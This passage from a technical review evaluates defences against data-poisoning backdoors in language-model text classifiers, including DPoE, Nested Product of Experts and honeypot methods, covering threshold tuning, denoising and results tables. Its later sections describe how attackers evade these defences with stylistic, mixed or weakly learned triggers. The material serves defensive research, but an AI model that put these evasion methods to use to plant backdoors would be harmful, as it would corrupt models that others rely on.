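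At c = 0.4 and 0.8, clean accuracy collapses because the rule discards so much clean data. Tang and colleagues don't explain why attack success also rises again, but most of these "successes" may be ordinary mistakes. At c = 0.8 on SST-2, the model misclassifies 32.9% of clean reviews, so it would misclassify roughly that share of triggered reviews even if it ignored the trigger. The measured attack success rate is 30.3%. On IMDB the two figures are 36.9% and 34.8%. At c = 0.05, by contrast, an error rate of about 6.5% can't account for attack success rates of 35% and 46%.

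Ordinary mistakes don't fully explain the result on IMDB at c = 0.4, where the attack succeeds 18.6% of the time and the error rate is 12.7%. The few poisoned examples that the honeypot misses may have more influence once much of the clean data is gone, but this is also conjecture. Testing the same reviews without the trigger would help separate the backdoor's effect from ordinary mistakes, since only the mistakes would remain.

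### Why not use a published value?

Tang and colleagues kept c at 0.1 for three text datasets, four language models and four kinds of trigger. With a word trigger on SST-2, attack success stayed between 6.3% and 7.8% as the poison rate rose from 2.5% to 12.5%. The same value worked on a pretrained image network with two simple triggers, with attack success of 8.8% and 10.8%. So a default can carry over to new data, at least when the trigger is simple.

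The default of 0.1 is slightly risky because the next lower value Tang and colleagues tried fails badly. They call the range from 0.1 to 0.3 robust, but they tested only 0.1 and 0.2 within it. Choosing 0.2 would keep a defender further from the value that fails, but it would reduce accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points.

Other defences give less reason to trust defaults. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most researchers had chosen their settings by experiment, without saying how to choose them in an unfamiliar situation. They ran 15 defences on three image datasets with the settings in each defence's official code. To measure each defence's consistency, they calculated how far its attack success rates on the three datasets were, on average, from their mean. For example, rates of 5%, 20% and 80% have a mean of 35% and an average distance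 of 30 points.

Most defences varied widely. Three had scores near zero, but on ImageNet, the largest dataset, two of these reduced accuracy to almost nothing and the third failed entirely. Zhang and colleagues' relative-difficulty weight, the defence closest to DPoE's rule, averaged 44.1% accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-100, while the least damaging defence averaged 82.4%.

Abad and colleagues acknowledge that several of the defences would probably do better with settings other than the defaults, but a defender who has no way to find those settings can't benefit. The attacker also chooses settings, such as the poison rate, and *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) had already warned that a defence that works against one set of them may not work against another.

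### A validation set made from suspect data

Normally, a developer would compare thresholds on a validation set of trusted examples, some with the trigger added. The defender here has neither the trusted examples nor the trigger, so Liu and colleagues build substitutes from the training data, which they call pseudo development sets:

1. Train the trigger-only model and the main model together with one choice of settings.
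2. Run both models on the training data and record each one's confidence in the label an example carries.
3. Put examples with very high trigger-only confidence, such as 1.0, and low main-model confidence, such as 0.2, in a pseudo-poisoned set.
4. Put examples with the reverse pattern in a pseudo-clean set.
5. Measure how often a main model predicts the given labels in each set, and prefer settings that score low on the first and high on the second.

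The argument for this method uses two equations:

acc* = (1 − α_c) · acc + α_c · asr

asr_p = (1 − α_p) · acc + α_p · asr

The defender wants to know the main model's true clean accuracy (acc) and true attack success rate (asr), but measures acc* on the pseudo-clean set and asr_p on the pseudo-poisoned set. The share of poisoned examples is α_c in the pseudo-clean set and α_p in the pseudo-poisoned set. The measured acc* is close to acc if α_c is close to 0, and asr_p is close to asr if α_p is close to 1.

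Suppose the main model has a clean accuracy of 92% and an attack success rate of 10%, and that 1% of the pseudo-clean set and 95% of the pseudo-poisoned set are poisoned. Then

acc* = 0.99 × 92% + 0.01 × 10% = 91.2%

asr_p = 0.05 × 92% + 0.95 × 10% = 14.1%

Both scores are near the true values, but the second gets worse quickly when the pseudo-poisoned set contains more clean examples. The next table shows this by comparing this model with one that is worse in both respects.

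| Share of poison in the pseudo-poisoned set | asr_p, better model (accuracy 92%, attack success 10%) | asr_p, worse model (84%, 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14.1% | 23.2% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 52.0% |
| 33% | 64.7% | 62.7% |

In the last row, the worse model has the lower asr_p because, when most of the set is clean, a model can lower asr_p by misclassifying clean examples. The defender would still be able to identify the worse model by its pseudo-clean score, which is 83.4% compared with 91.2% for the other model, so the defender needs both scores.

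The equations also assume that the examples in each set are typical. They use the overall clean accuracy for the clean examples in the pseudo-poisoned set, but those examples are there because a main model had low confidence in their labels, so its accuracy on them will be far below 92%.

In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues had no pseudo-clean set and measured acc* on the whole training set. They argued that poison rates are usually low enough to ignore the term with asr, but they also tested attacks with 20% poison, where the term matters a lot. On SST-2 with a syntactic trigger, the undefended model had an accuracy of 89.7% and an attack success rate of 95.8%, compared with 88.7% and 21.7% for DPoE. With these figures, the equation gives an acc* of 91% for the undefended model and 75% for DPoE. The score would have favoured the undefended model because the attack succeeded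 more often on it, which is a good reason for the later change to a pseudo-clean set.

### The models choose their own test

The most serious objection to this method is that it is circular, because it uses the models being tested to select the test examples. In the simplest case, this fixes the result in advance. Every example in the pseudo-poisoned set has a main-model confidence below 0.2, so if there are five classes or fewer, some other label must have a higher probability. That main model therefore never predicts the given label, and its asr_p is zero. Its score on the pseudo-clean set is 100% for the same reason.

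To learn anything from the test, the defender has to build the sets with one pair of models and use them to test main models trained with other settings. The defender can also select examples by the trigger-only model's confidence alone, as the first version of DPoE did with a threshold such as 0.9. The main model can then fail the test, but the set will contain more easy clean examples, such as "A wonderful film".

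Neither option reveals a trigger that the trigger-only model has missed. Suppose an attacker uses both "cf" and a sentence structure as triggers, and the trigger-only model learns only "cf". The main model then learns the sentence structure and becomes confident about the false labels that go with it, while the trigger-only model is unsure of them. This pattern is supposed to identify clean data, so these poisoned examples can end up in the pseudo-clean set. A main model then scores higher on them the more reliably it predicts the false labels.

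Graf and colleagues recognised part of this problem when they extended DPoE to several triggers. They warn that a defence which has learned only one of the triggers can look "artificially promising", because the pseudo-poisoned set will contain only that one. Their answer is to compare the size of the set across settings as well as the score. They call this the detected poison rate:

d = (number of examples with r < R and q > B) / (number of training examples)

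r is the main model's confidence in the given label, q is the combined confidence of the weak models, and R and B are thresholds. In the paper's mixture of three triggers, 5% of the examples have a word trigger, 5% a sentence trigger and 10% a syntactic trigger. With perfect detection, a setting that catches all three would have d = 20%, while one that misses the syntactic trigger would have d = 10%. The defender could infer from the gap that the second setting misses some poisoned examples.

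This works only if at least one setting catches the syntactic trigger. If all of them miss it, d is 10% at every setting, and the defender can't tell that anything is wrong without knowing the true poison rate. A high d can also mislead, since a main model that has learned the task badly will have low confidence in many correct labels. The extra false alarms raise d just as better detection would.

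The thresholds R and B also affect d because they determine how many clean examples get into the set. Graf and colleagues note that lowering R to keep out easy clean examples may shrink the set. The defender therefore has to hold both thresholds fixed when comparing settings, but has no independent way to choose them.

Nested Product of Experts also needs some trusted data. Graf and colleagues use a small clean set to prepare the weak models and assume one for measuring the main model's ordinary accuracy. They say the method's main limitation is its number of settings. These include β and the weight of the denoising term, as well as the number of layers in the gate and the number in the weak models. Trying every combination of three values for these four settings would take 81 training runs. Individual runs can also be misleading. When Abad and colleagues repeated one simple attack ten times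 against each defence, clean accuracy was mostly stable, but attack success fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences.

### Planting a known trigger

The defender can avoid some of the circularity by attacking their own model. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), the defender uses trusted data to plant a BadNets backdoor in a model and looks for the settings that best remove it. *CSO-LLM* (2026) applies the idea to a detector for language models. The defender makes several copies of the suspect model, fine-tunes some on ordinary samples and plants a backdoor with the trigger "nb cf" in others. They choose the setting that detects the most planted backdoors while raising a false alarm on fewer than 10% of the other copies.

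A similar test could help set DPoE's threshold. The defender would add "nb cf" to a small share of the training examples, change their labels to a chosen one, and train with several values of γ. They could measure the planted trigger's success rate exactly by adding it to held-out examples and counting how many predictions switch to the chosen label. The held-out examples could come from the suspect data, so this test would need no trusted set.

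A setting tuned on a planted trigger may suit only that trigger. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of branch size, for example, a defender who tuned with a fixed patch would have had no reason to prefer the one size that also stopped the complicated triggers. Planting several kinds of trigger would help, though they might take up capacity that the weak model needs to learn the attacker's trigger.

### Letting the data set the cut-off

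Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, calculate a cut-off from the suspect data. They train an image network for a few warm-up epochs and measure the entropy of its prediction for every example, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The cut-off is the average entropy of the examples the network classifies correctly, averaged over the warm-up epochs. The number of examples above the cut-off determines how many to keep. After further training, they keep that many of the examples the network is most uncertain about and train a new model on them.

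If four correctly classified images have entropies of 0.02, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.40, the cut-off is their average, 0.14, and only the last image exceeds it. A few uncertain examples can raise the average, so the rule may discard more than half the data even when none is poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger accept this because they want a subset that is good enough for training, not every clean example. The cut-off adapts to the dataset, but it still relies on poisoned examples having low entropy. For subtle triggers such as slight warping, Zhao and Wressnegger had to add a step that makes the network less certain about clean examples.

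Their experiments also suggest caution about scoring examples only once, as is done to build the pseudo development sets. On CIFAR-10 with a faint-pattern trigger, selecting examples by their entropy at a single epoch often admitted many poisoned ones, especially late in training, when the network had also become confident about clean images. Summing entropy over many epochs nearly eliminated the poisoned examples from the selection, but summing the network's lack of confidence in its top prediction, a measure closer to the one DPoE uses, did not.

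Another way to avoid circular judgements is to use a model never trained on the suspect data. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, to help separate clean images from poisoned ones. The clean subset can replace the trusted data that many other defences need. Those defences did about as well with a clean subset extracted from 10% of the poisoned training set as with trusted data equal to 5% of the training set.

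### What a few trusted examples add

A small trusted set makes the problem much easier. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) uses 50 clean examples per class to choose between candidate models, and this still worked on SST-2 with 20 per class, or 40 reviews in total. The source of the examples also matters. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025) found that clean data from the same source as the training data preserved a model's ordinary performance but was less effective at removing backdoors.

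Trusted examples also let the defender choose a false-alarm rate. *Probe before You Talk* (2025), which detects triggered prompts to language models, sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on about 100 harmless examples. This threshold should flag about 5% of harmless inputs. In tests, it flagged 5% to 8% of them and caught at least 99% of the triggered ones.

For DPoE, the defender could set γ at the 95th percentile of the trigger-only model's confidence on trusted reviews. At a poison rate of 5%, this threshold would flag as many clean examples as poisoned ones, even if the model caught 95% of the poison. The trusted reviews should be part of the training data. Otherwise, the trigger-only model will probably be less confident about them than about clean reviews it has trained on, and the threshold will be too low.

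*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses trusted data only to monitor ordinary performance. The method removes suspicious directions from a model that processes images and text, and the defender chooses how many to remove. The defender starts with ten and reduces the number only if performance on clean data drops noticeably, because removing too few may leave part of the backdoor in place.

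The same rule would work well on Tang and colleagues' results. A defender who raised c until accuracy fell sharply, then went back one step, would choose 0.2 on both datasets and get attack success rates of 6.3% and 7.0%. About 100 trusted reviews would probably be enough to notice the ten-point drop on SST-2, but the six-point drop on IMDB would be less clear.

At a low poison rate, the defender might not need trusted reviews. With 5% poison, the model's agreement with the labels on a held-out part of the suspect SST-2 data would fall from about 89% at c = 0.2 to 80% at c = 0.4, which is nearly as visible as the drop on clean data. But this reasoning is hindsight, based on two datasets and one simple trigger. The rule also works only if some range of thresholds keeps out the poison without much loss of accuracy, and there may be no such range for a trigger that the weak model barely learns.

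## What experiments show about the denoising step

Liu and colleagues assumed that a defender has no trusted data, so they chose DPoE's settings with pseudo development sets. Their results therefore reflect any bad choices this method led to.

The experiments used the base version of BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2, the offensive tweets and AG News, with four attacks on each dataset. The word-trigger and sentence-trigger attacks each poisoned 5% of the training examples, and the syntactic-trigger attack poisoned 20%. The fourth attack also poisoned 20%, giving each poisoned example one of the three trigger types at random.

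The later version of the paper, which Liu and colleagues published at NAACL in June 2024, covers product of experts (PoE) alone and with each of the four denoising steps in all twelve settings. PoE alone is the right baseline for judging the noise weight, because a comparison with undefended training would combine the effect of the weight with that of PoE.

### What the noise weight changed

Adding the noise weight to PoE raised clean accuracy in ten of the twelve settings and lowered the attack success rate in seven. If the weight had no effect and each result were an independent coin toss, accuracy would rise in ten or more settings about 2% of the time, and attack success would fall in seven or more about 39% of the time. The results aren't independent, because the settings share three datasets and one model. Even so, the evidence that the weight improves accuracy is much stronger than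 the evidence that it lowers attack success.

The effect also varied by dataset, which the totals don't show. On AG News, down-weighting raised accuracy by 1.6 to 4.5 points, but attack success rose slightly under all four attacks. On the film reviews and tweets, attack success fell in seven of eight settings.

In every AG News setting, the weight improved accuracy as intended, recovering at least a third of what PoE alone had lost, and nearly all of it in the best setting. This supports the idea that wrong labels do more harm once the model can't use the trigger to predict them. On SST-2, PoE alone had lost little accuracy, so there was little to recover.

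The small rise in attack success on AG News is harder to explain, because a more accurate model makes fewer ordinary mistakes, which should lower the measured rate a little. The trigger has therefore probably gained some influence, possibly because the weight also slows the trigger-only model's training, so that model learns less of the trigger. But the change is slight and each setting was run only once, so it could also be chance.

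The effect was much larger on SST-2 with syntactic triggers, where attack success fell from 29.06% with PoE alone to 14.69% with the weight, about ten points below the 25.22% of a model that never saw any poison. The defended model may cope better with awkward paraphrases. It may also have overcorrected and learned to associate the attacker's sentence structure with the other class. Attack success covers only reviews from outside the target class, so it can't distinguish these explanations. Adding the trigger to reviews from the target class would help, since an overcorrected model would misclassify many of them.

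### Three remedies that need no suspects

The other three denoising steps work without any estimate of which examples are poisoned.

R-Drop builds on dropout, the common practice of switching off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. The training program runs each text through the main model twice, with different units switched off, and penalises disagreement between the two predictions. In the form that Graf and colleagues use, the loss is

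L = CE(p̂) + α · KL(p₁, p₂)

CE is the cross-entropy of the joint prediction, p₁ and p₂ are the main model's two predictions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0.23 if the two passes put 90% and 60% on "positive", but only 0.002 if they put 90% and 88% on it. A model that has memorised a wrong label from incidental details of one text will often change its prediction when some of its units are missing, so the penalty discourages such memorising.

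Label smoothing changes the training target for an example labeled "positive" from 100% "positive" to, say, 95% "positive" and 5% "negative". This stops the model from becoming extremely confident about any label, right or wrong.

Symmetric cross-entropy adds a second term to the usual loss:

L = −a log f + c (1 − f)

Here f is the predicted probability of the given label, and a and c are constants. The second term comes from swapping the label and the prediction in the cross-entropy formula and replacing the logarithm of zero with a fixed number. This term never exceeds c, whereas ordinary cross-entropy grows without limit as f approaches zero.

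The table gives the size of the push on the given label's logit. For illustration, it assumes two classes, smoothing to 95%, a = 0.1 and c = 1.

| Probability of the given label, f | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Symmetric cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.01 |

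Label smoothing hardly reduces the gradient from a label to which the model assigns very low probability. It mainly affects labels that already have high probability, where the gradient can reverse. Symmetric cross-entropy does nearly the opposite, giving very low-probability labels little weight.

This makes symmetric cross-entropy a useful complement to the noise weight. Suppose f is DPoE's joint probability and the main model is still undecided. A poisoned review whose trigger the trigger-only model has missed might have b = 0.1, so f is also 0.1. The noise weight leaves the push at 0.90, while symmetric cross-entropy cuts it to 0.18. For an annotator's mistake with b = 0.05, symmetric cross-entropy cuts the push from 0.95 to 0.14.

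The noise weight reduces the push of a poisoned review far more than symmetric cross-entropy does, if the trigger-only model has detected the review. When b = 0.99 and the main model puts 1% on the false label, the push is 0.005 with the noise weight and 0.30 with symmetric cross-entropy. Symmetric cross-entropy also doesn't distinguish an annotator's mistake from a hard clean review. It reduces the push of the ironic "Wonderful, if you enjoy watching paint dry" from 0.95 to 0.14, although the main model should learn from such examples.

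None of the four denoising steps was best in all of Liu and colleagues' settings. On SST-2 with syntactic triggers, the noise weight had a lower attack success rate than R-Drop (14.69% against 23.03%). Graf and colleagues still judged R-Drop the most effective of the four overall and built it into Nested Product of Experts, the main successor to DPoE. That method therefore doesn't weight examples by the trigger-only model's confidence.

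The experiments add evidence that PoE needs some form of denoising. The table gives Nested Product of Experts' clean accuracy in percent, first without R-Drop and then with it.

| Trigger | SST-2 | Offensive tweets | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 91.8 → 92.2 | 82.5 → 81.8 | 92.8 → 96.8 |
| Sentence | 91.3 → 93.0 | 81.8 → 83.8 | 90.8 → 97.0 |
| Syntactic | 90.4 → 91.8 | 82.7 → 84.1 | 84.4 → 97.6 |
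| All three mixed | 89.0 → 91.8 | 81.4 → 81.7 | 91.4 → 96.0 |

With the denoising step, accuracy rose in eleven of twelve settings and attack success fell in nine. But with a sentence trigger on TREC, attack success rose from 3.0% to 16.7%. Graf and colleagues caution that they tuned for accuracy and low attack success at once, so a gain in one may partly reflect a choice made to improve the other.

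The large gains are on TREC, which has six classes, just as the noise weight's large gains were on AG News, which has four. Denoising may help more when there are more classes because a larger share of the examples with the target label are mislabeled. Suppose all classes are the same size and the attacker relabels 20% of the data as the target class, taking texts only from other classes. The mislabeled share is then 29% with two classes, 44% with four, and 55% with six. This can't be the whole explanation, because PoE's losses on AG News did not grow with the poison rate.

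### The same method in two versions of the paper

The first version, from May 2023, tested only SST-2 and only the noise weight. All figures in the table are percentages.

| SST-2, first version | Word | Sentence | Syntactic | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 97.81 | 99.78 | 95.83 | 92.77 |
| Attack success, ONION | 40.30 | 75.60 | 93.49 | not tested |
| Attack success, DPoE | 13.93 | 21.16 | 21.71 | 25.98 |
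| Attack success, unpoisoned model | 11.18 | 21.93 | 25.22 | 19.44 |
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 90.94 | 91.32 | 89.73 | 90.50 |
| Clean accuracy, DPoE | 90.72 | 90.77 | 88.69 | 90.12 |

ONION, an older defence, deletes words that make a sentence less fluent, so it is unlikely to stop a trigger that contains no odd word. DPoE scored within three points of the unpoisoned model on word triggers and slightly below it on sentence and syntactic triggers. On mixed triggers it scored 6.5 points above the unpoisoned model, which suggests that some of the backdoor survived.

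Liu and colleagues took the good clean accuracy as a sign that the denoising worked. But the first version of the paper has no results for PoE alone, so we can't tell what the weight contributed. Accuracy under the syntactic attack was also a point lower than with no defence.

In the later version, the figure for the noise weight against syntactic triggers on SST-2 is 14.69% instead of 21.71%. Both versions use the same model, dataset and poison rate, and both report an accuracy of 91.16% for the unpoisoned model. The change in how Liu and colleagues chose their settings may explain the difference, but so may chance, since neither version reports the spread over repeated runs.

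The honeypot experiments give a rough idea of how large that spread might be. Tang and colleagues ran each experiment three times, with different random seeds and a randomly chosen target class. With BERT-base on SST-2 and a syntactic trigger, attack success had a standard deviation of 5 points. If DPoE varies as much, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 7 points. The change between the two versions could then easily be chance. R-Drop's 8-point disadvantage is barely larger than that standard deviation, and the 14-point gain over PoE alone is only about twice as large. DPoE may vary less than the honeypot, or more, but gaps of this size are not enough to rank the four denoising steps.

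Accuracy varies less, with standard deviations between 0.7 and 1.0 points for BERT-base on SST-2. The gain of 4.5 points on AG News is hard to attribute to chance. The smallest gain, 1.6 points, would be unconvincing without the other three gains.

Results also vary between research groups, even for simple defences. With ONION as the defence, word-trigger attacks on SST-2 succeeded 18.8% of the time in Graf and colleagues' tests and 21.9% in Tang and colleagues' tests, which used a different model. Liu and colleagues report 40.3%, a figure they took from earlier papers.

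### A rerun of DPoE that failed

Chance and tuning affect the results even more when the trigger-only model fails to learn the trigger. This seems to have happened when Graf and colleagues reran DPoE with R-Drop against syntactic triggers on SST-2 and got an attack success rate of 90.6% instead of 23.03%.

The attack was about equally strong in both papers. It succeeded 95.6% of the time against an undefended model in Graf and colleagues' tests and 95.8% in Liu and colleagues', while the rates for unpoisoned models were 27.2% and 25.2%. Two of Graf and colleagues' three authors, Liu and Chen, had also worked on DPoE, so they knew the method. But DPoE was the competing method in this comparison, and its new settings may have been worse than the original ones.

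The rerun's other results were mixed:

| DPoE with R-Drop, attack success in percent | SST-2 | Offensive tweets | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 9.3 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Sentence | 12.5 | 17.9 | 24.1 |
| Syntactic | 90.6 | 7.9 | 87.2 |
| All three mixed | 34.6 | 3.1 | 14.5 |

On TREC, the syntactic trigger succeeded 87.2% of the time by itself, but the mixture succeeded only 14.5% of the time. Half of the triggered test questions in the mixture had the syntactic trigger, so it succeeded at most 29% of the time there. The defence thus blocked the trigger in the mixture but missed it when it was used alone, even though the mixture's training data contained half as many syntactic examples from which to learn it.

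Joint training could produce this kind of all-or-nothing result, because once one model learns the trigger, the other gets little training signal to learn it. A small difference in settings or starting weights could decide the outcome. Nobody has confirmed this explanation, but rerunning DPoE with many seeds and recording both models' confidence would be a simple test.

The failed rerun used R-Drop rather than the noise weight, so it is evidence about the stability of the whole framework but doesn't test the weight. The weight probably would not have prevented the failure, because it has no effect on poisoned examples that the trigger-only model misses.

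### Weighting by confidence without the product

The honeypot defence tests the weighting idea more cleanly than DPoE does. In Tang and colleagues' design, the weak model influences the main model only through the weights, so the difference from undefended training comes entirely from the weights. The table shows their results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2, in percent, with standard deviations over three runs for the honeypot's attack success.

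| | Word | Sentence | Bible style | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, no defence | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Attack success, best rival | 16.35 | 52.15 | 60.52 | 59.11 |
| Attack success, honeypot | 6.56 ± 1.91 | 7.71 ± 2.05 | 20.87 ± 3.90 | 22.90 ± 3.85 |
| Clean accuracy, no defence | 94.61 | 94.38 | 93.92 | 94.49 |
| Clean accuracy, honeypot | 93.71 | 92.39 | 93.15 | 93.34 |

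Moderate fitting was the best alternative in every column. It limits the model's capacity, the length of training and the learning rate, so that training stops after the model learns the task but before it learns the backdoor. The honeypot beat it by many times the standard deviation for every trigger except the rare word, where the gap was still about ten points. Accuracy fell by between 0.8 and 2.0 points.

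Tang and colleagues ran the same four attacks on three datasets and four models, for a total of 48 settings. Attack success ranged from 3.6% to 30.1%. It was usually lower for the larger models, and RoBERTa did better than BERT in most settings. Weighting examples by a weak model's confidence can therefore stop a backdoor without a product of experts, if the weak model starts training before the main model.

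The form of the weight made little difference. With a word trigger on SST-2, attack success was 6.56% when the rule dropped suspected examples completely, and 6.83% and 6.77% with two smoother rules. This comparison covers only one trigger, which the honeypot learns easily, so it is weak evidence about triggers that leave the honeypot uncertain.

It is hard to tell from the syntactic results how much of the backdoor remains, because Tang and colleagues don't report how often an unpoisoned model chooses the target class. Liu and colleagues' unpoisoned BERT put 25% of the paraphrased reviews in the target class, so the honeypot's 22.90% could be almost entirely ordinary mistakes. The comparison is loose because the paraphrasing tools and models differ.

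The results for offensive tweets are less favourable. With RoBERTa-base, the honeypot left a syntactic attack success rate of 28.4%, compared with 3.2% for Graf and colleagues' unpoisoned model. These rates may not be directly comparable, because Tang and colleagues picked the target class at random for each run. A classifier may mistake offensive tweets for harmless ones much more often than the reverse, so the rate for an unpoisoned model could depend heavily on which class is the target.

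### Newer models and generated text

All of this evidence comes from classification tasks, and almost all of it from BERT and RoBERTa, which date from 2018 and 2019. Liu and colleagues also applied the product of experts to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only with R-Drop, so that experiment gives no evidence about the noise weight. They leave text generation to future work.

No published study appears to have tested DPoE or the honeypot on a language model newer than Llama 2, or on text generation. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) credits the honeypot with large reductions in attack success for word, sentence, style and syntactic triggers, the same four attacks that Tang and colleagues used on the older models.

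Newer models need a defence too. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, planted backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attacks that changed labels succeeded every time against an undefended Llama 3.1 on SST-2, with all three types of trigger. Two of the four defences they tried, BEEAR and CRoW, cut the success rate to between 10.5% and 18.6%, about the same as DPoE's best result on BERT. Both did almost nothing against clean-label attacks.

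A working version of DPoE would still be valuable, mainly because CRoW needs some clean data. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) describes defences that act during fine-tuning as reliant on clean training samples and, citing earlier work, as ineffective in practice. DPoE and the honeypot don't rely on clean samples, but whether they are ineffective for current models is an open question.

*GradSentry* (2026) gives a reason for caution about carrying over the design. It finds poisoned examples in fine-tuning data from the gradients they produce in a large language model. Gradients at the output layer identified the poison almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which reflects both missed poison and false alarms) of 99.8 out of 100. Those in the attention weights of the lowest layer scored about 20 at best. The lowest layers could still be the best place for a trigger-only model, since DPoE uses a small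 model's confidence instead of gradients. But the finding that they are comes from RoBERTa, and somebody would have to repeat the probing on a current model.

The experiments also leave a gap at low poison rates. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, which also held when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo. The lowest rate Liu and colleagues tested was 5%, or 345 examples in a training set of 6,900 film-review sentences, the size Graf and colleagues used. In a fine-tuning set of a million examples, 345 would be about 0.03%, and the trigger-only model would rarely see one.

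*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) calls for defences in models that generate text, where a backdoor can produce insecure code or biased articles instead of a wrong label. DPoE's rule can't be applied directly to these models, because b is the probability of a single label and an answer consists of many tokens (words or parts of words). If the trigger-only model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.99, the probability of the whole answer is only 0.37, far below a threshold of 0.9. Averaging over tokens would avoid this, but it would make stock phrases in clean answers look suspicious.

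The attacker's answers may not resemble each other either. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, each poisoned example paired a harmful question and the trigger with a harmful answer to that question. A weak model could learn that the trigger predicts a compliant answer, and so become confident about an opening such as "Sure". The trigger would not help it predict the rest of the answer, which depends on the question. A rule that weights each token separately would then down-weight the opening and leave most of the harmful text at full weight.

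## Attacks that keep the signal weak or misleading

DPoE can down-weight a poisoned example only once the trigger-only model is confident about its label. An attacker can therefore evade it by keeping that model's confidence low or by poisoning examples without changing their correct labels, even if the main model could easily learn the trigger.

### Triggers that a shallow model misses

Stylistic triggers have produced the clearest failure so far. The attacker rewrites every poisoned text in one style, which spreads the signal over the whole text. Graf and colleagues poisoned 20% of three datasets this way and reran DPoE with R-Drop, the denoising step that penalises unstable predictions. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

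| Stylistic trigger | SST-2 | Offensive tweets | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.4 | 84.1 | 59.6 |
| DPoE, rerun | 85.1 | 82.7 | 58.1 |
| Nested PoE, unprepared weak models | 81.1 | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Nested PoE | 61.3 | 0.6 | 28.8 |
| Model trained without poison | 17.4 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

DPoE lowered attack success by less than two points on each dataset. Its clean accuracy stayed within a point of the undefended model's or exceeded it, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that the defense had failed. The noise weight would probably not have helped either.

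Nested PoE uses four weak models, but on SST-2 and TREC, they did hardly better than DPoE's one when they weren't trained in advance. Most of the improvement came from first training them to recognise made-up triggers of known types, which requires some trusted texts and a correct guess about which types to expect. Every attack in the experiments used a type of trigger that the weak models had been trained on in advance. Graf and colleagues trained one model on a stylistic trigger for the experiments that included stylistic triggers, and for the others they left style out and trained two models on a sentence trigger. The closest available evidence for an unfamiliar type is the poor results of the models without this advance training.

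The honeypot did much better against a stylistic trigger, holding the attack success rate to 20.9% on SST-2. But Tang and colleagues may have faced an easier trigger. Their biblical style succeeded every time against an undefended model with only 5% of the training data poisoned, while Graf and colleagues' trigger succeeded 86.4% of the time with 20% poisoned. A style with words like "thee" is close to a word trigger, whereas a change of tone might give the lowest layers little to detect.

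Even with the biblical style, attack success against the honeypot rose with the poison rate, reaching 24.0% at a poison rate of 7.5% and 28.7% at 12.5%. (The paper's text gives attack success as below 15% throughout, which contradicts its table.) Part of the rise is ordinary error, since clean accuracy fell by about two points. The rest may come from poisoned texts that the honeypot misses. If it misses a constant share, their number grows with the poison rate. Attack success did not rise this way with a word trigger.

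A style that the shallow layers miss may still be visible elsewhere. CUBE is a defence that clusters texts by a model's internal representations and removes suspicious ones. It cut the success rate of the stylistic attack on the tweets to 16.3%, but it failed on the other two datasets and also reduced clean accuracy on SST-2 to 36.7%.

### Several triggers at once

An attacker can also combine triggers of different types. Graf and colleagues designed Nested PoE for this case. They tested a mixture of word, sentence and syntactic triggers in 20% of the training data, then added a stylistic trigger in another 10%.

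| Attack success in percent | SST-2 | Offensive tweets | TREC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three triggers, no defence | 94.8 | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Three triggers, DPoE | 34.6 | 3.1 | 14.5 |
| Three triggers, Nested PoE unprepared | 19.7 | 1.5 | 76.8 |
| Three triggers, Nested PoE | 26.0 | 1.5 | 11.3 |
| Four triggers, no defence | 90.0 | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Four triggers, DPoE | 53.7 | 51.1 | 85.2 |
| Four triggers, Nested PoE unprepared | 69.0 | 34.9 | 70.2 |
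| Four triggers, Nested PoE | 44.7 | 43.6 | 10.8 |

Adding the fourth trigger, which is stylistic, also made the other three succeed more often against DPoE on TREC. A third of the triggered test questions in the larger mixture are stylistic, so that trigger can account for at most 33 points of the 85.2% attack success rate. The other 52 points must come from the word, sentence and syntactic triggers, which succeeded only 14.5% of the time without the stylistic one. Nested PoE has a milder version of the same problem on the tweets. It kept each of the four triggers below 2% when the attacker used them separately, but at least 10 points of the 43.6% success rate in the mixture come from triggers other than style.

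Competition for the weak model's limited capacity could explain this, as could an unlucky training run in which the main model learned the triggers first. The published averages don't distinguish between the two explanations.

With four triggers, preparation cut attack success on TREC from 70.2% to 10.8%. On the tweets, it raised attack success from 34.9% to 43.6%. Graf and colleagues suggest that practice on one trigger sometimes carries over to others of the same type.

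An average over several triggers also understates the danger, because an attacker can use whichever trigger works best. If the stylistic trigger worked every time and the other three never did, the average success rate would be 25%.

### Triggers loosely tied to the label

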